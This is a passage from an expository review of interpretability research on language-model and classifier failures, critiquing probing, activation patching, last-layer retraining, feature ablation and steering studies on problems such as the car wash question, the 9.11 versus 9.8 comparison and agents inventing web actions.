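The probe results support this only if the probes detect the constraint rather than a difference in wording. The study calls its questions CORE100, but they come from HOB and are not the validated minimal pairs. The researchers collected their data in May 2026, before the final CORE-100 existed. For all 14 models they tested, accuracy on the questions without constraints is within 3.4 points of the corresponding HOB score, so the study almost certainly used HOB's loose rewrites.

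The two versions in HOB differ in length by 10.2 words on average, and many describe different errands. A probe could therefore learn that rewrites tend to be longer or shorter, or that they more often mention collecting something small. The researchers kept all versions of a scenario in the same part of the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising particular scenarios, but it could still use wording that many rewrites share.

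The probes also worked in very early layers. Accuracy reached 80% by layer 3 in Qwen3-14B and 87.5% by layer 4 in GPT-OSS-20B, the latter close to its peak. A difference in wording would produce this pattern, though a model might also recognise the purpose of a trip early on. The study reports no comparison with a classifier that saw only the words of the prompts. If such a classifier did as well as the probes, their accuracy would be no evidence that the models had worked out the constraint.

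The loose pairs also affect how the study classifies the models' behaviour. It describes GPT-OSS-120B as mainly missing constraints and GPT-5.4 as balanced. But on the minimal pairs, GPT-OSS-120B applied absent constraints more often than it missed real ones, and only Llama 4 Scout applied absent constraints more often than GPT-5.4 did. The answer format also differed, so the rewrites may not fully explain the different results.

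### Whether patching shows a routing failure

Li, Krishnan and Padman then gave each question an extra sentence that stated the constraint outright. They saved the last token's hidden state at the layer where the probe worked best and copied it into a run on the original question. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the right answer's average lead over the tempting wrong one from 1.4 to 7.8 nats, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, this barely changed the lead (−0.07 nats).

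They interpret the first result as a repair and the second as a clear routing failure, in which the constraint is present but does not affect the answer. The direct evidence that a known constraint goes unused is therefore mostly a null result in one model.

The effect in Qwen3-14B is large, but it may not come from the constraint. The patch replaced the last token's entire hidden state, which by layer 27 may already have included the decision to drive. Copying that decision would raise the right answer's score whether or not the original run had represented the constraint. But on the questions without a constraint, the same patch reduced the right answer's lead by only 0.84 nats, and a copied decision to drive should have reduced it more.

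The average lead also favoured the correct answer before patching, so Qwen3-14B already answered many of the questions correctly. A count of wrong answers that became right would be better evidence that patching fixes errors than a rise in the average. The paper mentions a control that takes the copied state from a different scenario, but reports no results for it.

GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it may not yet favour an answer at the end of the prompt. If so, the saved state would favour "drive" no more than the original state did, and copying it would change nothing. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report how strongly the model favoured the right answer at that point when the prompt stated the constraint. An average near zero could also result from large effects on different questions cancelling out.

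The study also cites, as evidence of a routing failure, a weak correlation between the probe's output and the right answer's lead (0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B). But a low correlation is not evidence of such a failure if the calculation combined both versions of the question, as it appears to. A model that used the constraint perfectly would strongly favour driving in one version and walking in the other, so the right answer's lead would be the same in both while the probe's output would differ.

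Behavioural tests support the weaker claim that models have the relevant general knowledge but don't always apply it. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, Sonnet 4.5 corrected 95% of its wrong answers to the bare question, though the follow-up nearly gives the answer away.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Models sometimes noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

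However, in these cases the model had already shown knowledge of the problem, so they reveal little about the 29% to 60% of responses in which the same four models carried out the request without mentioning any problem. A model that can state a fact when asked directly may not have retrieved it while answering the original question.

Probing and patching on the CORE-100 pairs would be a much better test of the routing account, and Li and colleagues suggest this as a next step. The two versions in each pair differ by only a few words, so far fewer incidental differences could affect a probe's results.

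### Prompts, longer thinking and a problem with grading

Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that prompting hurts performance. They tested ten models with four prompts, including one that told the model to think step by step and one that told it to list the conditions needed to reach the goal. Accuracy barely changed on questions with a constraint but fell by 28 to 65 points on questions without one. Letting four models reason at greater length had a similar result.

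These figures depend on an AI judge, and such judges can be unreliable when the constraint is absent. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100 questions and gave it a description of the original constraint, even when they had removed that constraint from the question. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. Without the description, its grades were right for all 480 answers they checked.

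The prompting study used a different model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge, with HOB's grading prompt, which includes a description of the constraint. In HOB, the description for the edited questions said there was no constraint. The study doesn't report what description the judge received in the new experiments, but several results suggest that something went wrong with it.

DeepSeek R1 has no adjustable thinking budget, so changing that setting did nothing. Its accuracy on questions without constraints should have stayed near the 76% it scored in the ordinary test, but the study reports 17% to 20%. The study also reports an accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible.

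The results for step-by-step prompting also disagree sharply with those from CORE-100, where a program read each model's choice and no judge was involved. Both columns show how much more often the prompt made models choose wrongly when there was no constraint:

| Model | HOB questions, AI judge | CORE-100, choices read by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 points | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 points | 1.3 points |
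| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 points | 0.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 points | −0.5 points |

Li and colleagues also tested the prompt to list conditions on HOB, where it raised the share of constraint-free questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 58.9% to 70.9%. The other study reports that the same kind of prompt cut GPT-5.4's accuracy on such questions by 44.7 points. The two studies used different questions and answer formats, but the difference in questions is unlikely to explain these opposite results. The most likely explanation is a grading or data-handling error, and the claim that prompts do serious harm should be set aside until someone regrades the answers.

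Even so, the CORE-100 results suggest that prompting helps little. Li and colleagues made 12 planned comparisons, using three prompts on four models, and only one showed a reliable gain in selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps or resources raised its score by 0.041, but the same prompt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.056. This prompt resembles the instructions that worked so well for Jo, so success on one question with one model did not predict how well such instructions handle hidden constraints in general.

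Another prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, made errors more common. With it, DeepSeek R1 applied constraints that were not in the problem about 43% of the time, up from 12%.

Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check first whether a task was feasible greatly improved the performance of the two models they tried it on. But every request in their benchmark was impossible, so a model that had become more likely to reject any request, feasible or not, would have improved just as much.

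The evidence on longer thinking is mixed. In Tang's tests, extended thinking raised overall accuracy by only about three points for each of two models. But when chorrocks put a version of the car wash question to chatbots in May 2026, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with thinking off and passed with it on. GPT-5.4 failed both ways. chorrocks tried each setting only once, and the GPT models gave word-for-word identical wrong answers with thinking off, so these failures may not be independent.

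These tests did not pair the car wash question with a similar one where walking was the right answer, and Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of thinking on CORE-100. So it is unclear whether longer thinking helps a model notice when a trip requires the car or just makes it more likely to recommend driving.

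## Repairs as tests of the explanations

If an explanation of a failure is correct, changing the proposed cause should fix the failure on new inputs and leave other behaviour mostly intact. For example, small transformers learned multiplication once they were also trained to represent the column totals.

Side effects matter because a model usually gets most answers right to begin with. Suppose it is right on a share *a* of questions, and a repair fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers but breaks a share *b* of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

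$$\Delta = (1-a)\,f - a\,b$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, a repair that fixes 30% of its errors and breaks 4% of its right answers lowers its accuracy by 0.6 points.

A repair can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. It may supply the answer instead of restoring the computation. For example, a hidden state copied into the car wash question may already have contained the decision to drive. A repair may also work on a component that has no special role. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) looked for edits that make a model more truthful. For five of 24 randomly chosen attention heads, editing that head alone worked as well as editing the heads that probes had selected. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a successful edit also doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the change, or the best place to make it.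 A good test therefore compares the repair with changes of the same size elsewhere in the model.

### Image classifiers that had already learned the right features

A classifier that relies on backgrounds may never have learned what the animals look like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested these two possibilities on several datasets, including Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The Waterbirds training set has 4,555 birds on a matching background (water or land) and only 240 on a mismatched one.

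The last layer of such a network scores each class with a weighted sum of the features *h*(*x*) that the earlier layers extract from picture *x*:

$$\text{scores} = W\,h(x) + c$$

The researchers kept *h* fixed and fitted new values of W and c on a small set with equal numbers of examples of each combination of label and background. The new layer can only change the weight of existing features, so if accuracy rises on the unusual combinations, the earlier layers must already have extracted something useful about the birds.

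| Task (misleading clue) | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond or not (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Does one sentence contradict another? (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (mentions of social groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

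Overall accuracy fell because it weights each group by how common it was in training, where the shortcut usually works.

Tests on plain grey backgrounds gave similar evidence. A network whose training birds had always matched their background scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures but 94% when the background was grey. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had features for birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. But the researchers also found usable features in networks trained from scratch on pairs of small stacked images, with an easy clue on top and a harder one below. They did not find them in the hardest case, where the top image always predicted the label and the bottom one showed a car or a truck.

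The explanation that networks learn useful features but underuse them fits some shortcuts better than others. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

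Researchers can also easily be wrong about why a repair works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer helps mainly when it improves the balance of groups. The researchers had first suspected that training bunches the features of each class tightly around an average dominated by the common groups, and that fresh data undoes the resulting bias, but their measurements didn't support this. Earlier studies had reported gains even when the new data was as unbalanced as the old, but some methods had improved the balance indirectly by giving more weight to examples the original network got wrong. When the balance stayed the same as in training, retraining was no better than ordinary training. The repair therefore depends on finding enough examples where the shortcut fails.

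### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, repaired a classifier without any such examples. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite a hidden state **x** as a sum of a few recognisable features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Each **v**ᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and fᵢ is that feature's activation, which is usually zero. **b** is the same for every input, and **ε** is the part the autoencoder misses, which here is 1% to 15% of the variation.

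The classifier, built on a language model with 70 million parameters, had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In training, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers found 67 features that mattered to the classifier and looked at the text that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

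| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers chose the features by interpreting them, so the repair also tests those interpretations, which seem to have been broadly right. Switching off individual neurons worked less well. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender bias, accuracy on professions reached only 75.5%.

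The task was easy in one respect, because gender is irrelevant to every biography. The method would be harder to apply to the car wash question. Distance is irrelevant when the car has to be at the destination, but it matters for a trip to get coffee, so switching off the features for distance would damage the answer about coffee.

### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce demonstrated Monitor, a tool that groups a model's active neurons by automatically written descriptions of what activates them. When Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, the active groups included neurons associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses. Suppressing such neurons corrected the answer. This suggested that the model was treating the numbers as dates or verses, which would explain the error because 11 September comes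 after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after 9:8.

The repair is good evidence that these neurons contributed to the wrong answer, but weaker evidence about what they represent. A neuron that fires on Bible verses might respond to any two whole numbers with punctuation between them. Suppressing it could then help even if the mistake had nothing to do with the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to tokenisation instead. Tokenisers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", so a model may compare the 11 with the last part of the other number.

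Neither explanation predicts which pairs of numbers the model will get wrong. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tested five pairs on the same model in a question-and-answer format. The model was wrong about 9.8 and 9.11 and about 10.9 and 10.11, but right about 8.7 and 8.12 and about 3.4 and 3.25. It should have been wrong about all four if it were reading the numbers as dates or Bible verses, or comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers. The fame of September 11 might explain the error on 9.8 and 9.11, but not the one on 10.9 and 10.11.

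Sandoval also repaired the first error by copying the output of one layer's attention from a differently worded prompt that the model answered correctly. Sandoval reports success in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, but all of them used the same prompt with random sampling turned off, so they amount to a single observation. The same repair never worked on 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also writes in the main text that the format "Q: ... A:" always fails, but lists it in an appendix as the format that always succeeds. The paper's larger claim, that even-numbered attention heads compare numbers and odd-numbered ones don't, needs replication before anyone relies on it.

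*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) studied number comparison more generally and gives better evidence that models encode information they don't use. Small open models correctly picked the larger of two numbers in different notations only 50% to 70% of the time, although probes could read the answer from their hidden states much more reliably. Training the models to encode the comparison better also improved their answers. This supports a link between the representation and the answer, though such training can also change other parts of a model.

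### Fragile Reasoning and its types of failure

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested models on altered problems, examined the models' hidden states and then tried repairs. They made 677 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They changed only the names in 341 pairs and only the format of the numbers in 336, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a *flip* when a model solved the original but not the altered version.

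| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs | Failures recovered by patching | Failures fixed by the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

These rates are surprisingly high for such small edits. But the rates leave out problems that a model got wrong at first and right after the edit, so they overstate the net loss of accuracy. The new number format might also have changed how models wrote their answers. If a model wrote "18 dollars" where the grader expected "18", a correct answer could count as a flip, and the paper doesn't explain how such answers were graded.

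To find where the two versions diverge, the researchers used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final prediction step to the hidden states of earlier layers. In Mistral, the predicted tokens first differed at layer 9.1 on average for flipped problems and at layer 11.6 for the others. The other two models showed gaps of about two layers. The researchers also measured how often the difference grew from one layer to the next:

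$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{\text{layers at which the difference grows}}{\text{layers after the first difference}}$$

This index averaged 0.616 for Mistral's flipped problems and 0.545 for its stable ones. A flipped problem would have a higher index than a stable one 68% of the time in Mistral, 59% in Llama 3 and 56% in Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

For activation patching, they took the first 60 flips from each model and replaced the hidden states of the altered words with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. They also switched off whole attention or MLP sublayers. From the results they defined three types of failure:

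- **Localised** failures, found in Llama 3: patching recovers more than half. The researchers infer that the effect of the new wording passes through a narrow part of the network.
- **Distributed** failures, found in Mistral: patching recovers fewer than 10%, and switching off attention recovers more than switching off MLPs.
- **Entangled** failures, found in Qwen: patching again recovers fewer than 10%, but switching off MLPs recovers more than switching off attention.

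The evidence for separating distributed from entangled failures is weak. Attention led MLPs by 27 to 21 in Mistral, and MLPs led attention by 29 to 24 in Qwen, but these differences are too small to establish two kinds of failure. Each type was also found in only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the results. For instance, their tokenisers split numbers differently, which could affect how well patching works when "$5" becomes "5 dollars".

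The researchers then tried repairs that don't need the original problem. One was to add a *steering vector*, the average difference between the hidden states for original and altered problems, while the model read an altered problem. This fixed 27 of Llama 3's 222 failures. Further training of layers 3 to 5 fixed 25. A direct edit to Qwen's MLP weights slightly worsened its performance.

Patching recovered 72% of Llama 3's failures and steering fixed 12%, probably because patching gives each failed problem the hidden states from its own successful run, while a steering vector makes the same average correction to every problem. The gap suggests that most of the needed correction is specific to each problem, even when it is applied at one layer.

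Han and colleagues conclude that the types predict how hard a failure is to repair, because Llama 3's failures were the easiest to fix. But with three models, Llama 3 would come first a third of the time by chance. The paper reports no repairs with random vectors or random layers, and doesn't report how many right answers the repairs made wrong. If Llama 3 had solved all of the roughly 450 altered problems that did not flip, making 6% of those answers wrong would have cancelled the 27 successes. Han and colleagues also don't say whether they tested the steering vectors on different problems from the ones they used to calculate them.

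The study's results allow a rough estimate of how well a random control would perform. For the average Llama 3 failure, switching off a single attention sublayer corrected the answer at 5.78 of the model's 32 layers. Choosing a layer at random would therefore work about 18% of the time, more often than the best targeted repair. For Qwen's MLPs, a random choice would work about 8% of the time, close to the model's repair rate of 7.2%. The comparison is rough because the ablations covered only 60 failures per model and may have used a different scoring method from the repairs. Still, many of these wrong answers may be so close to right that almost any disturbance can change them.

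### Giving shortcut examples less weight

Researchers can also change the training that produced the shortcut. If a model learns a shortcut because most examples reward it, giving those examples less weight should lead it to a different rule. This works on standard image tests. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups a network handles worst, reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. That is close to the 92.9% from retraining only the last layer.

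Group DRO needs to know each example's group. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to detect shortcut examples from their *gradients*, the changes to the weights that each example calls for. Let A be how closely an example's gradient matches the average gradient on a separate validation set, from −1 to 1. Let R be the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning steps. With the paper's settings, the example's shortcut score and training weight are

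$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.6 and gets about 17% of the normal weight. The method also removes parts of the gradient that it treats as harmful.

On questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy over three invented tasks rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9%. Accuracy was 40.1% with reweighting alone and 40.5% with changing the gradients alone.

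These tasks are a poor model of how language models learn shortcuts. In one, the network must tell whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. As the paper describes the data, 70% of the training examples are labelled by the shortcut, apparently even where it gives the wrong answer, so 6 + 1 would be labelled as at least 10. The shortcut therefore fits most of the training labels, so ordinary training is likely to learn it. The 500 validation examples are all labelled by the true rule, and the new method can learn from them which rule to prefer. Cao and colleagues don't compare the method with training directly on those 500 examples. The network had 3.2 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models in *Fragile Reasoning*.

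### An agent that invents buttons

When a language model acts as an agent, for example by using websites, each decision changes what it sees next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied why such an agent tries to use parts of a web page that don't exist. They gave Qwen2.5 7B a list of the available actions at each step. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. It invented 32.6% of 2,071 actions.

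A probe could partly predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, it would rank them correctly 80% of the time. Pushing the hidden states along a direction found by a probe fixed 85% of the invented actions and broke 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. However, an action counts as fixed if it is on the list, so it may not help with the task.

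Steering lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list from JSON to a numbered list. The direction must therefore have carried information about the format as well as about whether an action existed. Testing on new inputs in the same format would not reveal this kind of failure.

Repairs aimed at particular components did much worse. The best combination, which strengthened the attention heads in layer 22 and weakened three MLPs, fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. At those rates, the share of invented actions would fall only from 32.6% to about 31%. Another combination broke 27.6% of valid actions. When the researchers disrupted single components to make the model invent actions, it produced meaningless strings, such as a long row of zeros, rather than plausible button names like "Search".

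The information the agent used to make a decision also varied from step to step. Scrambling the model's internal representation of the list often made no difference if the agent had used the same element before, because it could recover the name from its own history. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled way, and such pairs were hard to make. Removing the action the agent had chosen led it to invent an action only 38% of the time, and after a single step the two runs had reached different pages. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current methods can detect and redirect the agent's decision but can't explain how the agent makes it.

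### Whether any repair carries over to frontier models

None of these studies shows that a repair based on an internal explanation generalises to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Most of the repaired language models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Back-patching worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but choosing the layers required knowing the right answer. Outside researchers usually can't run such experiments on frontier models because the leading developers rarely release the weights. Aghzal and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Orgad and colleagues that found few cases in which interpretability research had led to concrete improvements in performance.

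Longer reasoning and tools reduce errors in frontier models. But they give the model more steps or a different way to calculate, so their success doesn't show what inside the model caused the errors.

A better test of the explanations could use the few questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed nearly every time in the 2026 exam. Its developer could look for what differs inside the model when it processes one of these questions rather than the close variants it solved, change that, and then try the same change on failed questions from other families. The change should correct more of these failures than a random change of the same size, without making the model fail questions it solved before.
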